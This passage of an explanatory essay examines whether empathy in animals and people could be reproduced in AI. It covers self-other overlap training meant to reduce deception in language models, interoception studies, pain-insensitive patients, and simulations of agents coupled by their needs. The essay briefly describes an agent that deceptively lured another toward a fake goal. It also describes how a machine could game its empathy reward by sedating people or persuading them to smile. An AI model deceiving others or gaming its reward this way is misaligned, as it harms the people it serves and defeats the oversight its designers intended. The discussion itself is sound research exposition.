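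Too much overlap would make an assistant useless, because a user who asked for a sandwich might find that the assistant had made one for itself. The trained models had not entirely lost the distinction between self and other. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, two of the models always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and the third did so 95% of the time. Carauleanu and colleagues also suggest adding a term to the loss that penalises any change in useful behaviour. They did not use one with the language models, but they did in a small simulation in which one agent had learned to lure another towards a fake goal. After overlap training, that agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

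Unlike rewarding honest answers, which could teach a model to give answers its trainers like while keeping its aims, this method changes the model's internal processing directly. It is unknown whether it would work on a model that was trying to hide something, though Carauleanu and colleagues proposed testing this. Nobody outside AE Studio seems to have published a retest of the method, and all three models are much weaker than today's best.

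### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that care might develop without such training. He argued that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. As support he cited mirror neurons and people's empathy for animals. He thinks this empathy arises because we model others "with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he called the most efficient way to do it.

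The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) had already made a similar argument in more detail in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. A brain or an AI that kept one set of concepts for itself and another for everyone else would need at least twice as much storage and data to learn them. An efficient learner should therefore represent "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" in similar ways. The learner also has to predict how rewarding situations will be, including ones it has never been in. If it has learned that its own pain is bad, it may mistakenly predict that your pain is bad for it too, and so be motivated to prevent your pain.

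Byrnes accepts that the representations overlap but argues that the learner would soon correct the mistake. Someone who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but one bite would correct this. The formula for how the brain corrects its predictions can be applied to empathy in the same way. Suppose a child who loves cake at first expects a reward of 2 from watching a friend eat some, but gets 0. If each experience halves the error, the expected reward falls to 1, then ½, then ¼. After five slices it is about 0.06, though the child still understands that the friend is enjoying the cake.

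In Carrillo and colleagues' recordings, activity in the rats' cingulate in response to another rat's shocks declined over repeated trials, but activity in response to the laser did not. We would expect this if the brain were learning that the other rat's shocks did not hurt the observer. But animals also respond less to almost anything that keeps happening, and the recordings covered only a short period.

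Since adult mammals do respond to others' distress, something must prevent the correction or produce the response in another way. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a young animal depends so much on others for its welfare that it may learn to value theirs. Byrnes replied that people readily drop other childhood habits once their situation changes. He thinks a specific evolved mechanism is necessary and may use brief moments of overlap as one of its inputs.

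Millidge agrees that an agent can understand others without caring about them. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly, could simulate a person's mind in detail and use the result only to exploit them. Millidge's argument applies to agents that learn to predict their rewards, and he presents it as speculative even for those agents.

If Sutskever's mechanism did work, it might lead an AI to favour other AIs over humans. Both Millidge and the perception-action model predict more empathy for those who resemble the observer. An AI has no mammalian body and may run as many copies in a data centre, so the beings most like it would be other AIs. Patel objected in the interview that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about all of them equally might give humans little weight. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life may not be the best goal.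 Training on human writing could make a model's representations of people and of itself more alike, as Millidge hopes, but a model can also learn from that writing how people manipulate one another.

Sutskever's argument also assumes that the AI will be sentient, which nobody knows how to establish. An AI without feelings could still use the same representations for itself and for people, but it would have no pain of its own to reuse in understanding theirs.

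Later in the interview, Sutskever said he feels strongly that evolution built social desires, such as the wish for others to think well of us, into the brain. He is puzzled by how it did so, because no sense organ detects social standing. He considered whether the genome might specify a place in the cortex where activity is rewarding, but rejected this because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions in the remaining half. If care for others is also built in, an AI would need a counterpart to whatever evolution added, even if it already used the same circuits to model itself and other people.

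## Does empathy depend on sensing one's own body?

Some theorists think the brain uses the system that regulates its own body to help work out what other people feel. If they are right, a creature with no body to look after might still recognise distress, but it would lack part of what makes distress matter to mammals. The evidence is mixed. People who sense their own heartbeat well are not reliably more empathic, and damage to the insula, which receives signals from inside the body, often leaves much of a person's empathy intact. People born unable to feel pain are the most informative cases, and they recognise it in others better than one might expect.

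### Predicting the body

The brain has to judge the state of the heart, gut and blood from signals that are often delayed or noisy. According to the theory of interoceptive inference, it does this by predicting the signals and correcting itself by the errors, as predictive processing assumes it does with sights and sounds. As with the pup's cry, the brain shifts its estimate by a fraction *k* of the error. The size of *k* depends on precision, which is how reliable the brain takes a source to be. In mathematical terms, precision is one divided by the variance, so a signal that fluctuates a great deal has low precision. In the simplest case:

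*k* = signal precision / (signal precision + prediction precision)

Suppose the brain predicts a heart rate of 70 beats a minute and the incoming signals suggest 90. If the prediction is three times as precise as the signals, *k* is ¼ and the estimate rises to 75. If the signals are three times as precise instead, *k* is ¾ and the estimate rises to 85.

The brain can also remove an error by changing the body. When the blood is colder than predicted, shivering warms it until the signals match the prediction. In allostasis, the brain makes such changes before they are needed. For instance, it predicts a faster heartbeat before a race, and the prediction speeds up the heart. Sight can also affect the weighting. Quattrocki and Friston suggest that seeing water raises the precision of thirst signals, so an animal might notice a mild thirst only when there is something to drink.

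The same model could help the brain interpret other people. *Interoceptive sensibility predicts the ability to infer others' emotional states* (Hübner, Trempler et al., 2021) gives the example of watching someone shiver. The observer's brain has learned from its own body that cold causes shivering, so it can infer cold from the shivering and predict how the cold would feel.

Signals from the observer's own skin conflict with this prediction. Suppose the sight of a shivering friend leads the brain to predict a coldness of 8 out of 10, while the observer's warm skin signals 0. If *k* is ¾, the estimate falls to 2 and the observer barely registers the friend's discomfort. If the brain lowers the precision of the skin signals until *k* is ⅛, the estimate only falls to 7. The same prediction errors drive shivering, so giving them less weight also keeps the observer's body from acting as though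 it were cold. The brain must still keep track of whose coldness it is estimating, or the observer would feel the friend's discomfort as their own. Quattrocki and Friston propose that autistic people have trouble turning down their bodily signals in this way, and that this makes it harder for them to attend to others.

This calculation does not explain why the observer would fetch the friend a coat. To motivate help, the estimate would have to feel somewhat unpleasant to the observer, as being cold does, and theorists disagree about what makes a bodily state unpleasant.

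### Feelings as readings and as guesses

In the 1880s William James and Carl Lange argued that emotions are perceptions of bodily change, so we feel afraid because we tremble. Two modern theories resemble this one. The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig traced nerve pathways that carry signals about temperature, pain and the organs to the back of the insula. He argued in *How do you feel — now?* (2009) that the insula passes this information forward to its front part, the anterior insula, which produces the conscious feeling. Damasio also treats feelings as the brain's perception of the body, but gives the brainstem a larger role in producing them.

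The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett think an emotion is the brain's best explanation of its bodily signals, given the situation and past experience. *Listen to your inner body* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes this view as a development of James and Lange's. In Seth and Barrett's view, the same bodily state can become different emotions, so a pounding heart might be fear on a dark street and excitement at a concert. Barrett adds that people learn their emotion concepts from those around them.

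If a feeling is a reading of the body, sharing another person's feeling requires a change in the observer's own body, or at least in the brain's map of it. Damasio allows for changes in the map alone, which he calls an "as-if body loop". If a feeling is instead an inference, the observer needs to predict accurately what the other person's situation would do to a body. The observer could learn to do this from other people's behaviour and descriptions as well as from experience, and might then come close to sharing a sensation without ever having had it.

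### Infants and their carers

A human newborn cannot feed itself or keep itself warm for long, so other people do much of its allostasis for it. In 2018 Shir Atzil, Barrett and colleagues proposed that this is why babies become attached to people. On their account, a baby learns that a particular voice, smell and face predict milk, warmth and calm, and comes to value the person who brings them, without needing an innate social motive.

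Aikaterini Fotopoulou and Manos Tsakiris argued in 2017 that carers help babies learn what their own sensations mean. A hungry baby may feel only a vague discomfort. When milk ends the discomfort and a blanket does not, the baby's brain gains evidence that the discomfort was hunger. Quattrocki and Friston propose that eye contact and a mother's tone of voice may lead the baby's brain to give more weight to signals from its body, so the baby would learn most about its body when it is with other people.

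Mammalian mothers certainly regulate their infants' bodies. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Myron Hofer found that rat pups' heart rates dropped after he removed their mother, and that supplying milk to their stomachs prevented the drop. Whether this regulation causes attachment is less certain. In Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, infant monkeys clung to a cloth model of a mother even when a wire one supplied the milk, so feeding cannot be the whole cause. Atzil and colleagues could reply that soft contact also calms the body, but almost anything an infant likes will calm it, which makes their theory hard to test.

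Attachment also differs from concern. A baby that values its mother because she keeps it warm has a reason to stay near her but no obvious reason to comfort her. Young mice can look after siblings without earlier social experience, which suggests that at least some care need not be learned from being cared for, although a mother had presumably kept them alive until then. Humans have much longer to learn in childhood, so Atzil and colleagues could still be right about children.

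### Counting heartbeats

If people use their own bodies to understand others' feelings, those who sense their bodies well might be more empathic. Most tests of this idea use heartbeat counting. A person sits still and silently counts their heartbeats for 25 to 100 seconds, without taking their pulse, while a sensor records the true number. The score is

1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

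averaged over several trials. Someone who counts 30 of 40 beats scores 0.75.

Hübner and colleagues distinguish this kind of accuracy from interoceptive sensibility, which is how well people believe they sense their bodies, and from awareness, which is how closely that belief matches their accuracy. They measured sensibility with a questionnaire. *Heartfelt empathy?* (2015), which Tsakiris co-wrote, used heartbeat counting, as did Imafuku, Fukushima and colleagues' *Interoception is associated with the impact of eye contact* (2020).

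| Experiment | People | Bodily sensing compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heartfelt empathy?*, first | 86 | Questionnaire on concern, distress and perspective-taking | No significant correlation |
| *Heartfelt empathy?*, second | 34 | Questionnaire that included emotional contagion | No significant correlation |
| *Heartfelt empathy?*, third | 97 | Naming emotions from photographs of eyes | No significant correlation (−0.10) |
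| Imafuku and colleagues | 78 | Copying a filmed smile | 0.57 when the model looked at the viewer, 0.03 when the model looked away |
| Hübner and colleagues | 46 | Speed of recognising happy and fearful faces | People who reported more bodily sensing were faster |

A fourth experiment in *Heartfelt empathy?* also found no relationship between heartbeat counting and the ability to take another person's viewpoint. The second experiment was small, but the first and third would probably have detected a correlation of about 0.3. Any link between heartbeat counting and these kinds of empathy is therefore probably weak.

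Imafuku and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, and it held for men and women separately. They were testing Quattrocki and Friston's proposal that social cues make the brain give more weight to bodily signals. They considered the proposal influential but lacking direct evidence. The result fits the proposal, because eye contact is such a cue. The better counters were probably not just more attentive, because then they would have copied more of the other smiles too. However, people can copy a smile without feeling happy or caring about the person who smiled, and a third of the participants never copied one.

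*Heartfelt empathy?* describes an experiment by Delphine Grynberg and Olga Pollatos that comes closer to measuring concern. People who were good at counting their own heartbeats rated the pain in pictures as greater and felt more compassion for the people shown. They also reported more emotional arousal in general, so they may react more strongly to anything upsetting.

Heartbeat counting is a poor measure of bodily sensing, because people can score well without feeling their heartbeat. Someone who assumes their heart beats once a second and just counts seconds would score 0.86 if their true heart rate is 70 beats a minute, and 0.67 if it is 90. Both scores are at or above the averages in *Heartfelt empathy?*, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.67. Guessing would also explain why people with slower hearts scored higher in its first three experiments, with correlations between heart rate and score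 of about −0.4.

Other experiments support this criticism. In 1999 Sabine Windmann and colleagues altered the heart rates of patients with pacemakers, and found that the patients' heartbeat counts hardly changed in response. In 2018 Olivier Desmedt, Olivier Luminet and Olivier Corneille found that scores fell sharply when they told people to report only beats they had actually felt. Imafuku and colleagues gave a similar instruction, and their participants' scores did not correlate significantly with heart rate, which is a point in favour of their result.

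A better measure might not settle the question, because the theory does not clearly predict a positive correlation. Someone with precise bodily signals can learn a better model of what cold or fear does to a body, but those signals will also more strongly contradict what the person infers about someone else. The two effects could cancel out. *Shared Characteristics of Intrinsic Connectivity Networks Underlying Interoceptive Awareness and Empathy* (Stoica and Depue, 2020) found a hint of this in 26 people. Stronger connections between one frontal region and an attention network were associated with more shared feeling but less awareness of the body. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only large correlations.

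The brain may also use bodily signals that never reach consciousness, which neither heartbeat counting nor questionnaires would measure. If so, the null results don't count against the theory, but the positive results also give it little support.

### Scans and injuries of the insula

Brain scans offer evidence that does not depend on what people notice about their bodies. In Singer and colleagues' 2004 scans, a woman's anterior insula responded both to her own pain and to her partner's, while her posterior insula responded only to her own. This fits Craig's account, in which the body's signals reach the posterior insula before the anterior. When people empathise, they therefore seem to reuse a later stage of bodily processing rather than the raw sensation.

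The response also depends on how the other person differs from the observer. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety told volunteers about patients who felt no pain during surgical procedures but felt pain at a soft touch. Empathy for these patients' pain activated the insula and cingulate as usual. The volunteers had presumably never found a soft touch painful, so they must have adjusted their response to what they knew about the patients.

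But the anterior insula also responds to disgust, threats and the expectation of pain, so researchers cannot tell from its activity which feeling someone has, or whether they are sharing another person's. Injuries to the region are more informative because they can show whether empathy suffers without it.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, showed photographs of people in pain to patients with brain lesions. Patients with damage to the anterior insula were slower and less accurate at judging whether others were in pain. Painful pictures also normally interfere with people's performance on a second task unrelated to pain, but they did not have their usual effect on these patients. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate had neither deficit.

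Mount Sinai's press release *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy* called the anterior insula "the only activity center of empathy". It also reports that only three patients had lesions there, all from the removal of tumours. The experiment tested whether people noticed pain in photographs, which is a small part of empathy. The result for the cingulate seems to conflict with Carrillo and colleagues' finding that rats with a silenced cingulate froze less when another rat was shocked. But the two experiments measured very different things, so the cingulate could matter for catching distress and not for recognising it.

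A larger study found much less impairment. Holtmann, Schloßmacher and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of emotional valence and intensity on cognitive and affective empathy*, showed 20 patients with insula damage and 24 healthy people videos of someone talking about an event in their life. The viewers continuously rated either the speaker's feelings or their own. The patients judged the speakers' feelings as well as the healthy viewers did. The two groups differed only when the speaker was mildly unhappy, in which case the patients felt less unhappy than the speaker did. Holtmann and colleagues think the story and its social context may have helped the patients in a way that photographs of injuries would not.

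Results from other patients also vary. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* (Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues, 2015) reported that patients with insular damage were less sensitive to other people's emotions. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors*, a review, describes 27 stroke patients in whom loss of affective empathy was associated with damage to the anterior insula and the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. But another review, *Dynamical predictions of insular hubs for social cognition*, calls the findings from stroke patients particularly inconsistent, and mentions a patient who could still recognise and feel disgust after a stroke in the right insula. Some of the disagreement is probably because strokes and tumours rarely damage only one region.

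The insula may not even be essential for one's own feelings. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides and still found pain distressing. This fits Damasio's emphasis on the brainstem better than it fits Craig's theory. A patient who keeps empathy after losing the insula may therefore have kept their own feelings too, so such a patient is not evidence that empathy works without bodily feeling.

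### Alexithymia

People with alexithymia have a working insula but struggle to identify their own emotions. If empathy draws on the same processes as one's own feelings, they should have trouble with other people's emotions too, and on average they do. *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* describes an experiment in which people with high alexithymia saw less pain in others' faces. *The alexithymic brain* reports a brain-scanning experiment in which people saw a signal that their partner was about to feel pain. The anterior insula responded less in people with higher alexithymia scores, whether or not they were autistic.

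It is less clear that poor bodily sensing is the cause. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception and alexithymia* pooled 32 studies and found that people with more alexithymia reported sensing their bodies less accurately and trusting their sensations less, but also paying more attention to them and finding them more confusing. In terms of interoceptive inference, their bodily signals might be strong but imprecise. Or they might have difficulty with emotion concepts. Someone who cannot tell whether they are anxious or angry may have the same difficulty telling what a friend feels, regardless of their own bodily signals.

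Spinal cord injuries reduce bodily signals more directly, because they cut the brain off from much of the body. According to *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with these injuries have less interoceptive awareness and respond differently to others' pain. But many of them also live with chronic pain, and their brains reorganise after the injury, so the study could not rule out other causes. These people also felt pain normally before their injuries and may still use what they learned then.

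### People who have never felt pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a group of rare genetic disorders that leave people without protective pain from birth. Monarch Initiative's *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* lists several causes. In some forms, the nerve cells that detect injury do not develop properly. In others, the sodium channels these cells need to send signals are faulty. Patients may therefore have normal intelligence and nerves that look normal, as *The phenotype of congenital insensitivity to pain* (Woods, Babiker and Horrocks, 2015) notes. Some injure themselves repeatedly because they feel no pain to warn them to stop.

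If people could understand others' pain only by reusing their own, patients born unable to feel pain should be very bad at it. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that these patients judged pained faces well but underestimated the pain in silent clips of accidents. The patients had learned which injuries hurt, since their ratings were like everyone else's when painful situations were described in words. Their ratings of the silent clips also varied more from patient to patient, and they found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

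Some patients did better than others, and their judgements of pain, from both faces and accidents, were closely related to their general emotional empathy. The researchers found no such relationship among people who feel pain normally. Anyone who has burned a hand knows roughly what a burn feels like and does not need to be especially sensitive to others to judge one. A patient has to rely on a grimace, on what people have said about burns, or on imagination. In the formula's terms, the patient's prediction of how a burn feels has low precision, so a grimace can shift the estimate a long way, but without one the patient has little evidence to use.

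In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 other people while they looked at pained faces and at injuries, such as a finger caught in a pair of shears. The patients' anterior insula and the middle part of their cingulate responded normally. Danziger had expected the groups to differ greatly, but "we saw the contrary," he told Science News in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*.

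This weakens the case that these regions recreate the observer's own pain. Danziger and colleagues think the regions may respond to the emotional significance of the scene. Jarrett (2009) explains in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that the same regions are active during grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on emotional hurt. Interference from nearby bone prevented the researchers from measuring the amygdala, so some matching of pain might have taken place there undetected.

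In a later study quoted in NOI Group's *hard to ignore*, researchers applied normally painful stimuli to two people with the condition. Neither felt pain, but the brain regions that usually respond to pain were as active as in other people. A normal insula response therefore doesn't prove that someone is feeling pain or sharing another person's. But the patients' brains evidently do react to some injuries to their own bodies, and the patients might use that reaction, even without pain, to interpret other people's injuries.

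The two groups in Danziger's scans did differ in other ways. Bodily arousal rose with activity in the insula and cingulate in people who feel pain normally, but not in the patients, so the bodies of people who feel pain normally may be more involved when they see someone else's pain. Only among the patients did more empathic people have more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective. RISC's *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), a summary of the study, locates this activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when patients saw injuries and in the posterior cingulate when they saw faces.

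The questionnaire that predicted this activity measures affective empathy, according to *Walking a fine line*, a review about empathy in doctors. The patients who described themselves as most emotionally responsive engaged most with others' pain, so it would be wrong to conclude that the patients substitute reasoning for feeling. But these correlations are less secure than the main result. In a group of 13, only a correlation above about 0.55 is statistically significant, and finding no significant correlation in the other 13 people does not show that the groups differ.

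The patients may also be a poor guide to how everyone else empathises. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that their brains may have developed differently, and that other brain regions could activate the insula during deliberate perspective-taking. Its experiment used hypnosis to dull volunteers' pain, and their brains then responded less to pain in others. Rütgen and colleagues had found much the same with a placebo painkiller. Ordinary people therefore probably use their own pain system to empathise with pain, although the patients show that a person without one can reach similar judgements in another way.

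People often empathise with experiences they haven't had. In a Science News interview, pain researcher Marco Loggia asks how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain. *Pain suffering and the self* describes people born without a limb who saw that part of the body injured in someone else. Their anterior insula responded and they were distressed, although they could never have had that injury.

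People who cannot feel pain still get hungry, thirsty and short of breath, and they feel fear and grief. They lack only one kind of bodily signal, so their experience does not rule out a theory that bases empathy on the body as a whole. A stricter test would compare different forms of pain insensitivity. In one form, patients also cannot sweat and lack some of the nerve fibres that carry other signals from inside the body. If empathy depends on interoception in general, these patients should have more difficulty with other people's feelings than patients who have lost only pain. Nobody can study a person with no interoception at all, because the brain could not keep such a person alive for long.

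Danziger's experiments also measured how people judge and react to pain, but not whether they would help. The results suggest that a machine would not need to suffer as people do to recognise suffering, provided that people showed or told it what hurts. It might still need something of its own at stake before suffering mattered to it. Studying these patients cannot settle that, because they all had needs and grew up among people who met those needs.

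## Does having needs of its own make an agent care for others?

The evidence so far suggests that needs alone do not make an agent care for others. Some researchers think a machine that had to look after itself, as an animal that can starve or freeze does, would also come to care about others, because harm would mean something to it. But simulated agents with needs let their partners starve unless the programmers made the partner's need count as part of the agent's own. People with psychopathy also have the usual bodily needs, yet they show little concern for anyone else.

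### The vulnerability argument

Engineers usually think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that this leaves open whose goals they are. A chess program plays to win only because its programmers chose that goal, and losing makes no difference to it. Man and Damasio propose that a machine should put self-preservation above its other goals, as living things do. In animals, feelings reflect how well the body is doing and guide behaviour. A machine that regulated its own condition might acquire something like feelings, and therefore a reason to care about what it does.

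Most robots have little to regulate, because people keep them charged and repaired. Man and Damasio therefore suggest building robots from soft materials that contain sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a robot that would have to detect and repair a cut in its skin because the cut threatens the parts beneath. Self-preservation would not make such a robot kind, so Man and Damasio add empathy as a separate requirement. They expect the robot to behave ethically if there is an "obligatory link" between its feelings and those of others.

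In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, developed the idea into a warning. They argue that research on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising emotions and displaying suitable responses, and that this focus promotes sociopathic behaviour. In their view, only AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic would prevent it.

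1. A machine that reads feelings but has none of its own has no reason to avoid harming anyone.
2. A machine that must keep itself in working order has something at stake, and may come to have feelings about it.
3. If the machine is vulnerable in the ways that others are, and its feelings depend partly on theirs, harm to them will feel like harm to itself.
4. The machine will avoid whatever feels like harm to itself.
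5. A vulnerable, empathic machine will therefore avoid harming others.

The opening premise is too strong, because a designer can reward a machine for avoiding harm whether or not it feels anything. But such rewards may fail in situations the designer did not foresee. Jonas Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, told Crable that a model flexible enough to do good things nobody anticipated can also do bad ones.

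The rest of the argument combines three claims: needs give an agent something at stake, shared vulnerability lets it feel another's state, and feeling that state restrains it from doing harm. Any of these could be true without the others. A tiger has a great deal at stake, but as far as anyone knows it does not feel for the deer it hunts. A hospital visitor may feel a patient's pain and leave the room to escape it.

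### Two agents and one supply of food

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested whether an agent with needs would feed another agent. They extended the work in 2025. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which de Waal saw capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food, and the other, the Partner, cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The simulation restarts if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

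The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive from one step to the next. Yoshida and Man calculate the drive as −ln *P*, where *P* is a number they chose for how desirable each state is, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. In two of the four conditions, they also coupled the agents:

*D* = *D* of the Possessor + *w* × *D* of the Partner

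The coupling weight *w* was 0.5, so the Partner's drive counted half as much as the Possessor's own.

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Almost no sharing |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Almost no sharing |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Frequent sharing, whether or not the Partner needed food |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Sharing, especially when the Partner was Low |

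Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each condition. Both agents stayed alive for long periods only with coupling. The researchers then repeated the comparison in two more complicated environments. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent that ran low on energy or had an accident could not move until its partner brought food. Sharing again developed only with coupling.

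"Affective empathy" is too strong a term for what happened in the simplest environment. The Possessor in that condition received no information about the Partner's energy, and the coupling affected it only by changing which actions earned reward during training. It learned to pass food often, but it could not respond when the Partner was in trouble. Only the Possessor in the full condition could, because it both observed the Partner's energy and had a reason to act on it.

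### One choice, worked out

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, it stays High, with a drive of 0.05, and the Partner stays Low, with a drive of 3.00. If it passes the food, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor has a 10% risk of dropping to Low. The Possessor's expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. The better choice is the one with the lower total drive.

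| Choice | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total with *w* = 0 | Total with *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The Possessor does better to eat without coupling, but much better to pass when *w* is 0.5. Passing becomes the better choice once *w* exceeds 0.1, the chance that the Possessor's energy drops to Low. If that chance were 0.4, passing would be riskier and *w* would have to exceed 0.4. This calculation covers only one step, but Yoshida and Man's own analysis shows that an uncoupled Possessor always does best to eat, however likely its energy is to drop.

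This explains why observing the Partner made no difference. When *w* is 0, the Partner's energy has no effect on the total, so the Possessor has no use for information about it. The way Yoshida and Man set up the reward therefore implied that the two uncoupled conditions would fail, and training confirmed this. The success of the other two conditions also depended on the designers, who set *w* above zero. Having needs did not lead the Possessor to acquire a positive *w*.

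In this environment, the Possessor's own needs count against sharing. If its drive consisted only of the Partner's, passing would leave that drive at 0.05 and eating would leave it at 3.00, so it would pass without any coupling weight to tune. Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent. Doing so would have shown whether needs contribute anything to care beyond what the coupling provides. The Possessor is also not vulnerable by their definition, because low energy never makes it less able to act. Only the agents in the field were vulnerable, yet the Possessor still shared once its drive included the Partner's.

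### Reading another's needs from one's own

Needs might still help an agent to understand others. In the early experiments the Possessor received the Partner's energy level directly, but real animals have to work this out from faces, voices and movements. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor could see its own expression and sense its own energy, so it could learn to calculate its energy from its expression. It then applied the same calculation, which they call a self-decoder, to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy.

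This worked when the Partner's estimated drive also counted as part of the Possessor's. In the environment with a row of positions, Possessors with full empathy and a trained decoder kept both agents alive for an average of more than 2,600 steps. Possessors that could read the Partner's expression but lacked this coupling kept both alive for about 350. Energy fell by 0.003 a step there and an agent died at −1, so an unfed Partner that started at its set point of 0 would have lasted about 333 steps. The Possessors without coupling evidently gave their Partners very little food.

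Coupled Possessors lasted more than 1,100 steps on average even with an untrained decoder, which turned expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and suspect it happened because energy varied continuously in this environment, since untrained decoders gave no such benefit when energy was only High or Low. Coupling helped even when the Possessor misread its Partner, but with full empathy, training the decoder more than doubled how long both agents survived.

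Yoshida and Man gave both agents exactly the same network for producing expressions, and the decoder depends on this strong assumption. Animals of the same species may come close to meeting it. A robot that monitored its battery and joint wear would not learn from doing so what a human grimace means. It could learn that from people, as people born unable to feel pain learn which injuries hurt, but then its understanding would not come from its own needs.

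A decoder also creates a new way for an agent to earn reward without helping. The Possessor's reward depends on the drive it infers from the Partner's expression, and in the simulation only food could improve that expression. But a machine among people could lower its estimate of someone's distress by sedating them, persuading them to smile or looking away, which would be a machine's version of personal distress.

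### Might care develop because it pays?

In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the programmers coupled the agents. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that a vulnerable agent could come to value others without such built-in coupling. They start from two conditions of having a body. The agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage it, and it will eventually stop working unless it keeps acting to prevent this. An agent in that position should try to keep many futures open. Researchers measure this by the agent's empowerment, which is roughly how much influence its actions have over what happens next and falls to zero when the agent dies.

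Other agents can increase or reduce an agent's empowerment. Two robots that share tools and information can do things that neither could do alone, so each has a reason to keep the other working. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent has imperfect control over its own body, so the boundary between itself and the world is not fixed. The agent might come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself, and so protect that partner.

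The argument about shared tools is plausible, but it gives an agent a reason to protect others only while they are useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues list elder care among the jobs in which machines will need to care about people. Yet a frail patient who cannot cooperate adds little to a robot's options and may reduce them by taking up its time. The robot would also not come to treat such a patient as part of itself, because the patient is not a reliable partner. Christov-Moore and colleagues present their argument as a framework for future experiments, and they accept that agents may compete when one's gain seems to be another's loss.

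They cite Yoshida and Man's results in support, although those agents shared only after the programmers had coupled them. The results do not rule out their argument either, because Yoshida and Man hardly tested it. In the field, each agent might have kept its partner alive as insurance against accidents. But an agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Agents that planned further ahead, or had accidents more often, might have learned to help without coupling. Such help would be closer to reciprocity than to empathic concern.

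Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a simulated pet could move around more. The agent's objective was to keep a wide variety of actions and situations available, with no reward for helping, but the programmers had included the pet's situation in what the agent represented. This is another form of coupling, but it may not track the pet's welfare, since a pet running about in panic could provide as much variety as a contented one.

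### People with needs but little concern

Having needs does not seem to be enough to make an agent care for others. People with psychopathy get hungry, cold and tired, and they have plenty to lose, yet they care little about other people. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013) reports that extreme psychopathy affects 1–2% of the general population and as many as half of violent offenders.

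A defender of the vulnerability argument can reply that people with psychopathy lack fear, an important part of vulnerability. Marsh reviews experiments in which they sweated less than others while waiting for something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and startled less at a threat. Adolescents with psychopathic traits reported fewer bodily signs of fear during frightening events, and two said they had never been afraid. One bank robber did not understand why a teller had vomited on the money. He supposed he would be afraid if someone pointed a gun at him, but said he wouldn't throw up.

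People with psychopathy are also worse than others at recognising fear in faces, bodies and voices, but they recognise anger normally and feel at least as much of it as other people do. This match between the emotions they lack and the emotions they miss in others supports the claim that people use their own feelings to read other people's. However, the same fault in the brain could weaken both the feeling of fear and the ability to recognise it, so the match is not proof. Some researchers also doubt that the root problem is emotional. According to *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, they attribute the weak fear to a general problem with processing information, which makes people with psychopathy less responsive to threats.

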